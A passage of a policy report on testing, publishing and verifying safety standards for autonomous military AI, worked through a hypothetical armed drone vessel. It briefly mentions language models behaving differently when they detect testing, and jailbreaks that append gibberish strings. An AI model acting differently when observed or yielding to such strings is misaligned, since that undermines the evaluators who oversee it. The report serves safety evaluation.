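The British approach covers AI in general, so it avoids the American gap on decision support. But it depends heavily on the initial risk rating. A program that recommends targets could receive a low rating and never reach anyone senior if the project team describes it as a tool for organising information. The American rule is narrower, but it requires senior review for a weapon that chooses its own targets unless a specific exemption applies.

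Japan's reviewers first sort equipment by risk, according to whether AI affects the use of destructive force. The ministry also will not develop lethal weapons that operate entirely without human involvement. India's framework gives developers and evaluators a shared set of qualities to assess, which should help engineers, but its public description leaves unclear who could stop a weapon that scores badly.

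The other three countries have no known waiver, but their rules are not necessarily stricter, because a ministry can usually set aside its own guidance in an emergency without announcing it. The American clause is loose, but since the 2026 act each waiver should at least produce a written notice to Congress.

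## Testing: how much evidence shows that a system is safe enough

Suppose the vessel in the strait meets 100 harmless boats during trials and fires on none of them. A vessel that fires on 3 in every 100 harmless boats would have about a 5 percent chance of the same record, so the trials don't prove that the vessel is safe. In a strait where ten harmless boats pass every day, a vessel with that error rate would fire on one roughly every three days. The US directive requires "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected but doesn't set a number of trials. Statisticians can calculate one, but they have to rely on assumptions that often fail in a crisis.

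### How many clean trials it takes

Let p be the chance that the vessel fires by mistake in a single trial. It passes that trial with probability 1 − p, and if the trials are independent, it passes n of them in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Testers want a vessel that is too dangerous to field to pass no more than 5 percent of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

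n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

For a failure rate of 1 in 100, the formula gives 298.1, so testers need 299 trials without a failure. For low failure rates, the number of trials needed is close to 3 divided by the failure rate. Testers can continue after a failure, but they will then need more trials.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
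| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | about 474,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million | about 4.7 million |

If the vessel passes, testers can state with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below p. This means that a vessel with a failure rate of p or worse would have passed at most 5 percent of the time, not that this vessel has a 95 percent chance of being safe. The result is reassuring only if the developers had one attempt, because a vessel that fails once in 100 encounters has a better than even chance of passing the 299-trial test at least once in 14 attempts.

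Extending a test even once weakens the result. If testers plan 299 trials, see one failure and then decide to extend the test to 473 trials, the same vessel passes about 7.6 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. A standard should therefore fix the number of trials and permitted failures in advance, and require developers to report every attempt.

The test also often rejects vessels that are safe enough. A vessel twice as safe as required, with a failure rate of 1 in 200, has only a 22 percent chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. Even a vessel ten times as safe as required fails the test about a quarter of the time. Developers therefore need to exceed the required safety level by a large margin, and a navy in a hurry will be tempted to dismiss a failure as bad luck.

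### Why live trials are not enough

If a fleet has 10,000 encounters with harmless craft every year, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean ten mistaken shots a year. To limit mistaken shots to one a decade, the navy needs a rate of 1 in 100,000, and showing that takes about 300,000 trials without a failure.

A test range doing 20 runs every day would need 41 years to finish the trials. Ten ranges would need about four years, but if the developers replace the targeting software every year, the version being tested would be obsolete before the trials ended. Some conditions are also rare. If heavy rain coincides with dusk on 40 evenings a year and a crew can do three runs each evening, even 299 runs in those conditions would take two and a half years.

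The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which advises government teams on testing weapons during development, estimates that an autonomous system could easily face billions or trillions of combinations of conditions. For example, if fifteen factors such as wind, sun angle and nearby traffic have four settings each, there are more than a billion combinations.

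Testers can estimate an average failure rate from a sample of combinations, just as a pollster can survey a sample of voters. But the sample must resemble the encounters the vessel will really have, which requires knowing how often each combination occurs. A year of radar recordings might be enough to work this out for a strait in peacetime, but nobody has such records for a future crisis.

The trials must also be independent, and they often are not. If a team carries out 300 runs over 30 days, ten a day, and the result depends almost entirely on the day's weather, the ten runs on any one day count as little more than one. Thirty days without a failure would then rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 10.

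### Simulated encounters

Testers can simulate encounters in large numbers. If each of the 300,000 encounters lasts 20 minutes, 100 computers can finish them in six weeks, even if the vessel's software cannot run faster than real time. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, some decision software has this limit. Simulation also lets testers try situations that would endanger a real crew.

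The weakness is the difference between the simulated world and the real one, which the guidebook calls the "reality gap". Tests that cover huge numbers of situations must simplify them, while the most accurate tests are slow and expensive. The guidebook therefore recommends alternating between the two. Testers first run large batches in simulation to find the conditions where the system's performance starts to drop. They then use their live runs to test those conditions, because they learn little from a run that the system is certain to pass or fail. If the live and simulated results disagree, they correct the simulation and repeat the batch.

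A simulation's estimate of a rare error is hard to check with live trials. Suppose a simulation predicts that a vessel will fire by mistake once in 100,000 encounters, and the vessel then completes 300 live runs without a mistaken shot. That result is consistent with the prediction, but a vessel that fires by mistake once in 1,000 encounters would also have a 74 percent chance of completing 300 runs without one. The live runs therefore provide almost no evidence that the lower rate is correct.

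Testers can learn more by comparing quantities that vary from run to run, such as the distance at which the vessel recognises a boat. The guidebook advises comparing the spread of these results as well as their average. Suppose that in rain the average distance is 900 metres both in simulation and at sea, but the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 50 metres in simulation and 200 metres at sea. A tester who compared only the averages would approve the simulation. But if the distances follow a normal distribution, a boat gets within 700 metres before the vessel recognises it about 3 times in 100,000 in simulation and about 16 times in 100 at sea. At 700 metres, a boat travelling at 40 knots is less than ten seconds from the 500-metre line.

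CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) recommends that the Pentagon give testers and contractors common, validated simulation tools, which might include models of adversaries. Programmes would not have to build their own, but an error in a shared model, such as one of a rival's patrol boat, would affect all their tests, so at least one programme should keep an independent model. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* favours data from actual conditions wherever the risks are especially high. This is sound advice for encounters with ferries and fishing boats, which happen every day, but not for crises, where real data are scarce.

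A useful compromise is to put the real vessel to sea and feed simulated boats into its sensors. The test then includes real waves, a real lens and a real radio link, but the crew of the approaching boat is simulated.

### Looking for failures on purpose

Most random trials are wasted on easy encounters. In adversarial testing, people or software search for the conditions that make a system fail. Testers might vary the sun angle, the spray and a boat's speed in small steps, and build on whichever changes lower the vessel's confidence.

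Suppose testers find that with a low sun behind the boat and salt on the lens, the vessel mistakenly fires in 30 of 100 simulated runs. If these conditions occur together once in 5,000 encounters, they alone cause about 6 mistaken shots per 100,000 encounters, six times the limit. Testers can therefore reject a vessel after 100 well-chosen runs, while approving it would take 300,000 random ones.

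The method is much better for rejecting systems than for approving them. Testers who find no failures may have looked in the wrong places, and they cannot estimate a failure rate because they did not choose the conditions at random. They also need a basis for the figure of once in 5,000. The Department of Defense guidebook acknowledges that a simulated enemy reflects the testers' assumptions about how a real one would behave.

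Engineers can also find dangers by analysis before a trial. The guidebook describes a 2023 case study in which Bowers and Thomas examined plans to test an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network, software that learns patterns from examples. The aircraft had already gone through the mandatory airworthiness and safety checks. A team then traced which commands could be dangerous if they came too early, too late or not at all, and found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight test procedures. Some instructions for handing control between the pilot and the software were ambiguous, and the manoeuvre meant to make the handover safe may itself have been unsafe. This is one case, and the quality of such an analysis depends on who does it, but the analysis cost far less than finding the same problems in flight.

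### Narrower envelopes and separate safeguards

A navy can also reduce the evidence it needs by limiting how it uses the weapon. If it arms its vessels only during hours when ferries and fishing boats stay in port, encounters with harmless craft might fall from 10,000 a year to 1,000. One mistaken shot a decade would then be a rate of 1 in 10,000 encounters, and 30,000 trials without a mistaken shot would be enough.

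The drawback is that an enemy can wait until the vessels are locked. The vessel also has to detect when it leaves its operating envelope, which is easy when the limit is a line on a chart but hard when it depends on fog that thickens over an hour. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* suggests that the settings to which a weapon should be confined are harder to identify for AI-enabled weapons than for conventional ones.

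Adding a safeguard can reduce the number of trials needed far more. Suppose the targeting software and a separate gun lock each fail at most once in 316 trials. If they fail independently, both fail at most about once in 100,000. Showing this rate for one part with 95 percent confidence takes about 950 trials without a failure, so testing the two parts separately takes about 1,900 trials, instead of the 300,000 needed to test them together. Being 95 percent confident about both parts at once takes about 2,300. The guidebook similarly allows weaker evidence about a system's decisions if the system has a validated monitor that can block unsafe ones.

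As with the barriers in nuclear weapons, this works only if the failures are independent. If the lock fails in 1 of every 100 cases where the software fails, the combined rate is about 1 in 32,000, three times the limit. To check for independence, testers have to force the software to fail and see whether the lock still holds. For the lock's code, engineers can sometimes replace trials with a mathematical proof that it never permits a shot in certain states, but the proof doesn't cover hardware faults such as a corroded relay.

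### Fielding in stages and monitoring in use

Once a vessel is at sea, every encounter provides evidence. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* recommends graded autonomy, which it compares to how hospitals gradually reduce their supervision of trainee doctors. In the first year, the vessel could patrol with an unloaded gun and record each boat it would have fired on. In the second, it could carry ammunition but need an officer's approval for every shot.

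If none of the fleet's first 10,000 encounters would have led to a mistaken shot, that would rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 3,300. This is good evidence because the boats and the weather are real. But at this pace the navy would need 30 years to reach 300,000 encounters, and a year may pass without a crisis. Staged fielding is best at catching common faults before they can kill anyone.

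What counts as success at each stage also matters. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that in October 2026 the leaders of Project Agincourt, a Pentagon programme to speed up the adoption of autonomous systems, wrote that competitions, exercises and combat performance would determine which systems to expand. Combat is a poor test of whether a drone boat will hold its fire in peacetime, because most vessels that approach it in a war are hostile.

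Monitoring continues the test for as long as the weapon is in service. But if operators count only accidents, they discover a problem only after the harm that the standard is supposed to prevent. They should therefore count near misses, such as each time the gun lock stops a shot at a harmless boat. If the lock stops 100 mistaken shots for every one that gets through, a rising count can reveal a problem long before anyone dies.

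American practice is uneven. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on three projects did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after fielding (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). Officials on six had identified risks in using their systems in operations. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, but officials who did not know whether their system would be monitored had probably not planned for it.

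### Retesting after updates

Strictly speaking, a change to the targeting software resets the count of trials without a failure to zero, because the new version is a different system. No navy can repeat every trial after every change, so testers need a way to reuse evidence from earlier versions.

One method is to run the old and new versions of a system on the same recorded encounters. If they reach different decisions in 40 of 100,000 recordings, people can examine all 40. This is quick, and it can reveal where a retrained model has become worse. However, the recordings don't show how others would have reacted to a different decision, such as what the crew of an approaching boat would have done if the new version had turned towards them where the old one turned away.

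The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for testing AI under realistic conditions of use, requires an independent set of test data that developers never see, to stop them from tuning their software to a known test. This set must share no examples with the data used to train and adjust the model, and it must include unfamiliar situations and erroneous inputs. It should also grow over time, because developers learn a little about the hidden data from each test result. A developer who submits 50 versions and keeps the best one has partly fitted the software to the test.

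The tests themselves can be faulty, particularly when AI writes them. MeriTalk reports that the Pentagon's September 2026 instruction on software requires AI-written automated tests to get the same kind of review as other code. It also requires teams to record which models and significant datasets they used for testing. If the same AI model writes both the vessel's software and its tests, one misunderstanding about the rules for opening fire could appear in both.

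### A checklist from American and Chinese experts

In December 2024, American, Chinese, Indian and European experts completed a list of 22 practices for testing military AI, which CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarises. They had worked on it for nearly two years in an unofficial dialogue between academics, so it binds no government. Fifteen of the practices concern testing itself, and the rest cover matters such as incident investigations, publication and possible agreements.

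The list is a good way to find gaps in testing, such as those in the fair-weather trials of the vessel in the strait. Seven of its practices would have added the following to those trials.

| Practice | What it would have added to the vessel's trials |
|---|---|
| Test in conditions as close as possible to those of deployment | Rain, dusk and crews who behave like the rival's |
| Include edge cases and fail-safe modes | Runs with the radio link cut |
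| Specify how far to rely on simulation and how to validate it | A comparison of simulated and real recognition distances |
| Treat people as part of the system | A duty officer who has to supervise the vessel from shore |
| Identify catastrophic errors and how to prevent, detect and remedy them | A search for conditions in which it fires on a patrol boat |
| Analyse hazards again before use in a new setting | A fresh review before it leaves calm test waters for a disputed strait |
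| Check whether a fielded system still meets its goals | A count of near misses |

The summary contains no numbers, so a navy could satisfy every row of the table with either ten test runs in the rain or ten thousand. A fuller text of the list, *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* (test, evaluation, verification and validation), comes closest to setting a limit. It calls for testers to keep the errors of generative AI, which produces text and images, within "negligible limits" in critical decision support and weapon control, and to specify those limits clearly. A national standard that adopted the practices would still have to add a maximum failure rate, a confidence level and a permitted number of failures.

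The last practice on the list is the precautionary principle, which advises caution, pause and review when the effects of a new technology are unknown or disputed. The principle puts the burden of proof on the developers when officials judge test evidence. If the developers have only 300 clean runs, officials should treat the vessel as one that might fire on 1 harmless boat in 100, and decide whether to field it on that basis.

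American guidance is more detailed on methods but has a gap in its coverage of software that advises commanders. The Department of Defense manual, as issued in December 2024, excludes generative AI until test procedures for it mature, and the guidebook for autonomous systems excludes decision aids that do not act physically. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) deals with AI-enabled systems more generally.

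Evidence is also hardest to gather for decision support, because a realistic test needs experienced officers. If a staff college ran 60 simulated crises and the software never led a commander into a harmful escalation, that would rule out only a harmful escalation rate above about 1 in 20. If a language model picks up signs that it is being tested, it may also behave differently than it would in service, which makes its test results weaker evidence. The AI company Anthropic acknowledged this problem in its 2026 risk report, as Kumari reported in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

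No single test can show that a system is safe enough, so the guidebook recommends combining the results into an assurance case, a written argument that links each claim about a system to the evidence for it. Jin and Kapusta (2025) propose a framework of this kind for the Pentagon. An assurance case mainly helps a senior official see where evidence is missing. Anyone claiming that the vessel is safe in a crisis would have to cite evidence, and the official can ask what it is.

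### When clean results mislead

The formula assumes that the vessel will meet the same mix of conditions in service as in its trials. Suppose that it fires by mistake once in a million encounters in calm periods, but once in 500 in a crisis, when patrols come in fast and close. Suppose also that 2 percent of the fleet's 10,000 yearly encounters happen in crises. If testers run 300,000 trials in calm conditions only, the vessel has a 74 percent chance of passing without a failure. In service, the fleet would then fire by mistake about four times a decade, nearly always in a crisis.

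The remedy is to test crisis conditions separately. The fleet would have about 2,000 crisis encounters in a decade, so limiting mistaken shots in crises to one a decade means allowing no more than one per 2,000 encounters. Showing that the system meets this limit takes about 6,000 trials without a mistaken shot, or 300 days on one range at 20 runs a day. A navy with a limited budget should use most of its live runs to test crisis conditions and test calm conditions mostly through simulation and unarmed patrols. The crisis trials will still depend on a guess about how frightened crews behave.

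An enemy who adapts creates a different problem, because a failure rate describes encounters that happen by chance. Wallin and Reddie (2023), in *Time to Act*, point out that people have bypassed the safeguards of language models by adding strings of apparent gibberish to their requests. Such a string would almost never turn up in random trials. If a certain pattern of paint made the vessel mistake an attacking boat for a ferry, an enemy that discovered it would paint every boat that way, and the failure rate would rise from 1 in 100,000 to nearly 1 in 1. More random trials do not help here, so the navy needs people who keep attacking its own system and a way to correct the software quickly when they succeed.

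Failures can also be correlated across a fleet. Ten vessels with identical software will tend to make the same mistake, whereas ten human captains will make different ones. An average of one mistaken shot a decade could mean a single shot every ten years, or ten shots on one night in a century when unusual weather affects the whole fleet. A rival might accept that one shot was an accident but would be much less likely to believe that ten were. Buying software from two suppliers reduces this danger but may not remove it, since Wallin and Reddie note that distinct AI systems have been similar enough to share exploitable weaknesses. Test reports should therefore include the worst night a fleet could plausibly have, as well as the average.

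The hardest gap to close is that a navy cannot obtain the rival's own systems for testing. Even 300,000 encounters without incident against a simulated opponent are evidence only about that opponent. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* points out that Cold War inspectors could tell missiles apart by measuring neutrons, but AI models give off no comparable signal. The sensible response is to test the vessel against many different simulated opponents and judge it by its worst result. If encounters with 49 opponents never lead to shooting and those with the fiftieth do one time in ten, the average is only 1 in 500, but the fiftieth may be the one that resembles the rival.

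CSIS suggests that experts from several states jointly develop benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, for military AI. A benchmark for early-warning systems could check that they perform as expected and contain circuit breakers against an accidental nuclear launch. Each state could then run the same test on its own system without handing over the software. The owner of the vessel in the strait might learn something about its own warning system, but it would have to trust the score its rival reported.

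## Publishing the standard and making it credible without inspection

Neither navy in the strait has a right to inspect the other's software, so each must decide how much to believe of what the other publishes about its testing. The owner of the vessel can influence that decision through how much it discloses and in what form.

### Five levels of disclosure

| What the state publishes | What a rival learns | What it could exploit | What it could check |
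|---|---|---|---|
| A statement of principle | The government wants a reputation for care | Almost nothing | Whether the state's conduct plainly contradicts it |
| The text of the policy | Which weapons need testing, who approves them and who grants exceptions | Exemptions, and any limits on when a weapon may fire | Whether laws, budgets and officials' remarks match the text |
| The test process | How testers choose conditions, how many trials they run and how many failures they allow | Methods that would improve its own weapons | Whether the test ranges, staff and contracts exist |
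| Aggregate results | How many weapons passed, failed or received waivers | Signs that a class of weapon is not ready | Whether the figures fit earlier years and known accidents |
| Reports of accidents | How weapons have failed and what their owner changed | The fault, until engineers fix it | Accidents that its own forces saw |

A rival's engineers could learn a lot from a detailed description of a test process, but they would struggle to confirm that anyone follows it. An accident report can be easier to check because the rival's sailors may have been there. If a patrol crew filmed an autonomous vessel swerving at them, and the owner's report describes the same swerve at the same minute, the rival has some reason to believe a later report about an accident it did not see.

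Even a bare statement of principle has some use inside a government, because officials who want more testing can cite it when colleagues disagree. CNAS made this point in 2021 and also warned that a statement that clearly contradicts a state's actions can damage both the state's credibility and the principle.

The United States has published the text of its directive on autonomous weapons and several guides to testing. It says much less about results, and the 2025 accidents with its drone boats became public largely through journalists.

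### The case for publishing test processes

The 2021 CNAS report, by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, proposed that states publish details of how they test military AI but keep the technical capabilities of their systems secret. Their model was the legal weapons review, in which a government's lawyers check whether a new weapon would be lawful to use. The United States urges other states to conduct stringent reviews, but it does not share its reviews of specific weapons. Horowitz and Scharre thought the United States would be more willing to accept a similar arrangement for testing than a more intrusive one, and that countries wanting to learn from the American military might join.

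The navy could announce that it requires the vessel in the strait to complete 6,000 simulated crisis encounters without a mistaken shot, and that testers outside the programme choose the conditions. This would show a rival how seriously the navy takes testing. The navy would not disclose that a low sun and salt on the lens make the vessel fire on harmless boats, because an enemy could use that fault to provoke a shooting and blame the vessel's owner.

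The proposal also shares a weakness with the American legal reviews. Outsiders know the reviews exist but can't see whether one has ever stopped a weapon, and a test process published on the same terms would leave them equally unsure whether it had. Publishing yearly totals of passes and failures would help. CNAS itself argued that public statements about testing are more credible when accompanied by major investment in the institutions that do it.

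### When a reliable enemy weapon is preferable

Horowitz and Scharre worried mainly that, if the proposal succeeded, a rival would learn to test properly and its weapons would work better in a war, even though it would also have fewer accidents. They left open whether the accidents or the better weapons are the greater danger. The answer depends on a few quantities that a government can at least estimate.

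Let r be the number of accidental escalations per year that the rival's better testing would prevent, and A the average harm that each would do to the owner. Let w be the yearly chance of a deliberate war, and D the extra harm that the rival's improved weapons would do in it. The owner benefits from the rival's testing if

rA > wD.

In the earlier example with invented accident rates, a standard reduced a state's own accidents from 0.2 to 0.1 a year and accidents in encounters from 0.1 to 0.075. If the rival achieved the same reductions and one accident in twenty escalated, r would be 0.00625, or about one escalation prevented every 160 years. Suppose that an average escalation does the owner 10 units of harm and a deliberate war does 100. If the chance of such a war is 1 in 50 each year, the rival's testing helps the owner only if it adds less than about 3 units to the harm from that war.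 If the chance is 1 in 500, the limit rises to about 31 units.

So when accidents are common and a deliberate war is unlikely, a state should want its rival's weapons to be reliable. Ukraine, which is already at war, has little reason to help Russia build more dependable drones, although better target recognition might spare some civilians.

The kind of fault also matters. A torpedo that fails to explode mostly harms its owner, but a warning system that reports an imaginary attack endangers both sides. An armed patrol vessel is a mixed case. Better software for classifying boats would help it find attackers as well as spare fishermen, while a gun lock that holds when the radio link fails only prevents mistaken shots. The owner could therefore publish how the gun lock works and keep its classification methods secret, much as American officials in the 1960s let the Soviet Union know about the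 locks on their nuclear weapons.

The worry about publishing also assumes that the rival lacks knowledge. CNAS suggested limiting disclosure to high-level information for this reason, and competent engineers already know, for example, that boats should be tested in the rain. A careless programme usually lacks time, money or permission to fail a weapon, and publishing a test manual doesn't provide any of these.

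### Whether published limits help an attacker

An enemy can also use a safety rule to find weaknesses. The rule for a lost radio link already gives an enemy a reason to jam the link, and if the navy announces that its vessels fire at anything within 500 metres, an attacker can stop at 510 and launch a missile.

This is a good reason to keep exact thresholds secret, but a patrol crew can't stay outside a line it doesn't know about. The navy could solve this by asking all craft to keep 1,000 metres away without revealing the real firing line. It could also say that its vessels stop firing when they lose contact, without saying how quickly they stop or where the crewed boat that takes over is waiting.

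Rules that govern visible behaviour may not stay secret for long anyway. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a study of uncrewed ships and aircraft in the Indo-Pacific, notes that an adversary might provoke such a vehicle to learn how it was programmed. A rival that jams the link once a month and watches the vessel turn away each time will soon work out the rule, so the terminal's defence should not depend on keeping it secret.

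The problem is harder in wartime, when a navy may want to drop its peacetime limits without warning. The 2024 study recommends that Washington unilaterally declare rules for its uncrewed systems while reserving the right to suspend those rules at any time. That reservation is honest, but it leaves a patrol crew unsure whether the rules still apply. Promising a day's notice of any suspension would reassure the crew more, because the navy would be giving up some surprise, but few admirals would agree to it.

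### Why a rival may doubt the text

A rival can photograph the vessel's hull and gun but not its code. According to CNAS's 2024 study, autonomy is mostly a matter of software, so an autonomous weapon and a remotely piloted one can be practically indistinguishable. Software also changes quickly. A rival might read an accurate account of the tests a vessel passed in June, but an update could replace the tested version in July.

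The account could also be accurate but misleading. The same vessel might have a peacetime mode in which it needs permission to fire and a wartime mode in which it attacks anything inside a chosen area. The navy could truthfully describe its tests of the first mode and say nothing about the second.

*Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence* (Romansky, 2025) observes that many AI models are opaque even to their developers. It adds that this opacity, together with the technology's military importance, encourages states to be more secretive, which makes their capabilities and intentions harder to judge.

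A state that publishes its standard may also face criticism or disbelief. In CNAS's *Transcript from Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures* (2021), Kerstin Vignard of the UN's disarmament research institute said the United States drew heavy international criticism for its 2012 directive, although she considered publishing it an important step. Horowitz, on the same panel, guessed that some audiences do not believe the United States when it says it is not developing autonomous weapons.

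Even without certainty, a rival can adjust its estimate as evidence arrives. Suppose it thinks the owner is 40 percent likely to test properly. A statement of principle should not change that estimate, because careful and careless governments would both issue one. But suppose 80 percent of careful governments would publish yearly figures on failed tests and waivers, while only 20 percent of careless ones would, because the figures would embarrass them. A rival that sees the figures should raise its estimate to 73 percent. If it expected them and they do not appear, it should lower its estimate to 14 percent.

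### Signals that cost something

The waiver figures are persuasive in this example because they are a costly signal. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. Leaders tie their hands when they make a commitment that they would suffer for breaking, for instance because voters would punish them. They sink costs when they spend money upfront that they cannot recover whatever they do next, for instance by mobilising troops.

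*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) added installment costs and reducible costs to sunk costs and tied hands. Installment costs, such as the upkeep of a foreign base, fall due in the future whether or not the state keeps its word. Reducible costs are paid at the start, but the state can offset them later by keeping its word. In Quek's experiments, sunk costs, tied hands and installment costs made a signal more believable than a free one only when the cost was high, while reducible costs helped even when they were low.

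CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied these four mechanisms to AI in 2023. It classed public commitments to test as tying hands, and large investments in test facilities as sunk costs. A navy can use the same reasoning to compare the steps open to it.

A statute constrains a government more than a directive does, because ministers who want to weaken it must usually do so in front of the legislature. ARI wants Congress to set a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal force, partly because the Pentagon is fielding AI faster than Congress is acting. A statute is a weaker signal where the legislature never refuses the government anything, because ministers can pass one with little difficulty. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary. But a testing law also protects the country's own sailors, so their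 families would have reason to object if leaders broke it, whatever they thought about the rival.

An independent test office is partly a sunk cost and partly an installment cost, because the government pays to set it up and then pays its staff every year. The office is most convincing if it can publish findings that the navy dislikes. A public report that a prized weapon failed gives foreign readers evidence that the office is not there for show. The rival will also notice if the government later dismisses the staff.

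Publishing waiver counts costs little money but can badly embarrass a government. The counts need context, because zero waivers could mean that every weapon passed or that nobody reviewed any. Reporting that twelve weapons were reviewed, four sent back and one waived is much more informative. A careless government could invent such figures, but it would have to keep auditors, legislators and its own engineers from contradicting them. Releasing the count six months late would avoid showing an enemy during a crisis that the navy had just rushed out an untested weapon.

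Budgets are easier to check, since a foreign analyst can compare them with contracts and satellite pictures of the test range. If Quek's findings carry over from experiments to governments, small sums will achieve nothing. Suppose a fleet of armed vessels costs $2 billion. A $10 million test programme is 0.5 percent of that, and a rival may reasonably treat it as free. Running 6,000 live crisis trials at $20,000 each would cost $120 million, or 6 percent, which is harder to dismiss as public relations.

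The most convincing step a state can take is probably to admit an accident that nobody else knew about. Admitting one that the rival filmed is less convincing, because the state gives up almost nothing by doing so. A navy that has repeatedly reported accidents it could have hidden will also be easier to believe if one of its vessels later kills a rival's sailors and it says the software failed.

Reducible costs are less familiar. CSET's examples include investment in AI models that are easier to interpret. A separate mechanical gun lock might also qualify, because it makes each vessel more expensive and the navy recovers the expense through fewer accidents only if it uses the lock.

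Patell and Guest object to some of these signals. They argue that if a state is on the way to overwhelming power through AI, an aggressive government would pay any sunk cost that a peaceful one would, because it has even more to gain from keeping its rivals calm until it is ready. Their argument is strong against promises of peaceful intent but weaker against promises about testing. Even if a government builds test ranges only to look careful, its weapons will have fewer accidents if it uses them. A testing standard can therefore reassure a rival about accidents, but it does not show that the government will not attack, because an aggressor also wants weapons that work.

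A state's intentions can also change after it sends an honest signal, for example when a new government takes office. This is a reason to prefer signals that a state has to repeat every year, such as waiver counts and test budgets, to a single declaration.

### A doctrine the Pentagon did not release

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised version of its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures American forces use to choose targets. The document is unclassified, but the Pentagon did not publish it. Bloomberg, which reviewed the changes, reported in June that a new chapter on the future says the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines and adds material on reducing harm to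 civilians.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. A military planner in Beijing thus had a few quoted sentences from the doctrine and an official assurance that seemed to contradict them. They are compatible, because the doctrine describes the future and the assurance describes the present. But the planner would probably give more weight to the doctrine, because the Pentagon wrote it for its own officers and not to reassure foreigners. Publishing the doctrine would have confirmed the alarming sentence, but it would also have shown the planner the warnings in full.

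The Pentagon cleared its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons for public release, as Scharre notes, but the directive does not cover decision support, which Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, consider a neglected source of risk. A rival can therefore read the American rules for autonomous weapons but not the latest guidance on the software that may help decide where to send them.

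The Pentagon's withholding of the new doctrine is weak evidence that it wanted to hide its plans for autonomy, because it was already withholding the doctrine before it added the chapter on AI. Bloomberg reports that the Pentagon had also revised the doctrine in September 2024, and that in June 2026 the public could still find only the 2018 version. Some earlier editions had appeared online only after freedom-of-information requests. The United States did miss an easy chance to reassure others. Since the document is unclassified, a capable intelligence service may well have a copy, in which case the secrecy mainly affects allies, smaller states and American voters.

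### What a rival can see at sea

Rivals can check some promises without permission. Horowitz and Scharre pointed out in 2021 that other states can observe how an autonomous vehicle behaves even though they cannot see its code. CNAS's 2024 study sorted facts about uncrewed systems by whether an outsider could readily verify them. Several of its examples apply to the vessel in the strait.

| A rival can often check | A rival usually cannot check |
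|---|---|
| The vessel's position, speed and course | Whether software or a remote operator is in control |
| Its markings, lights and broadcast warnings | When it will open fire in an emergency |
| How it behaves in routine encounters | How many similar vessels are in the area |
| For some vessels, whether they carry weapons and of what type | How its owner will react if someone damages or seizes it |

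A drafter should turn as many promises as possible into behaviour from the left-hand column. For example, the navy could promise that its vessels will broadcast a warning at 1,000 metres, keep their guns pointed away from crewed boats in peacetime, and show an amber light and move away when they lose contact with shore. These promises give a foreign captain something to look for, unlike a claim such as "Our software identifies patrol boats reliably".

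Patrol crews could then record whether the vessel follows the rules in each encounter. If it does so in all of 60 encounters, the crews can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, a violation rate above about 5 percent. The owner might make the vessel comply only when the rival is watching, but this weakness is limited because the encounters most likely to cause escalation are those in which the rival is present. The larger weakness is that all 60 encounters may happen in calm periods, and the crews would learn nothing from them about a wartime mode that the owner has not switched on.

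Checking can be dangerous too. A captain who wants to know whether the vessel really holds its fire might charge at it, which is how the shooting in the strait began. Inviting foreign naval officers to watch a trial would be safer, and exchanging observers is a traditional confidence-building measure.

Such rules can be useful even if states sometimes break them. CNAS's 2024 study notes that Soviet warships deliberately bumped American ships in the 1980s, more than a decade after the two navies had agreed on rules for encounters at sea. The agreement nevertheless reduced the number and severity of collisions.

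Observable behaviour may also suit China better than formal inspection. According to the same study, Chinese experts tend to think verification favours the stronger side, and some believe the United States misused it against the Soviet Union. China also tends to see trust as a condition for verification, while Western governments hope verification will create trust. An American offer to exchange inspectors might therefore make Beijing more suspicious, whereas a light on a mast requires nothing from China.

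### What verification research could add

Nuclear inspectors can measure radiation, but AI models emit no comparable signal. Examining a model's internal workings is not yet a substitute. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* notes that the methods for doing this do not produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept as conclusive.

Most research on verifying compliance in AI starts from the computer chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check how a state uses them. Three use hardware: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. States could start using the methods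 that rely on people with relatively little preparation, although how well they work is uncertain. A state that wanted to cheat could probably get around the hardware methods until researchers solve a long list of problems.

Scale makes these methods hard for a navy to use. Baker and colleagues deal with projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, and some of the eight proposed agreements that *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares also set a threshold of computing power. A robot boat may carry only a few chips, and its developers might train its targeting software on a cluster too small for any such scheme to detect. The methods would be better suited to the large language models that advise headquarters.

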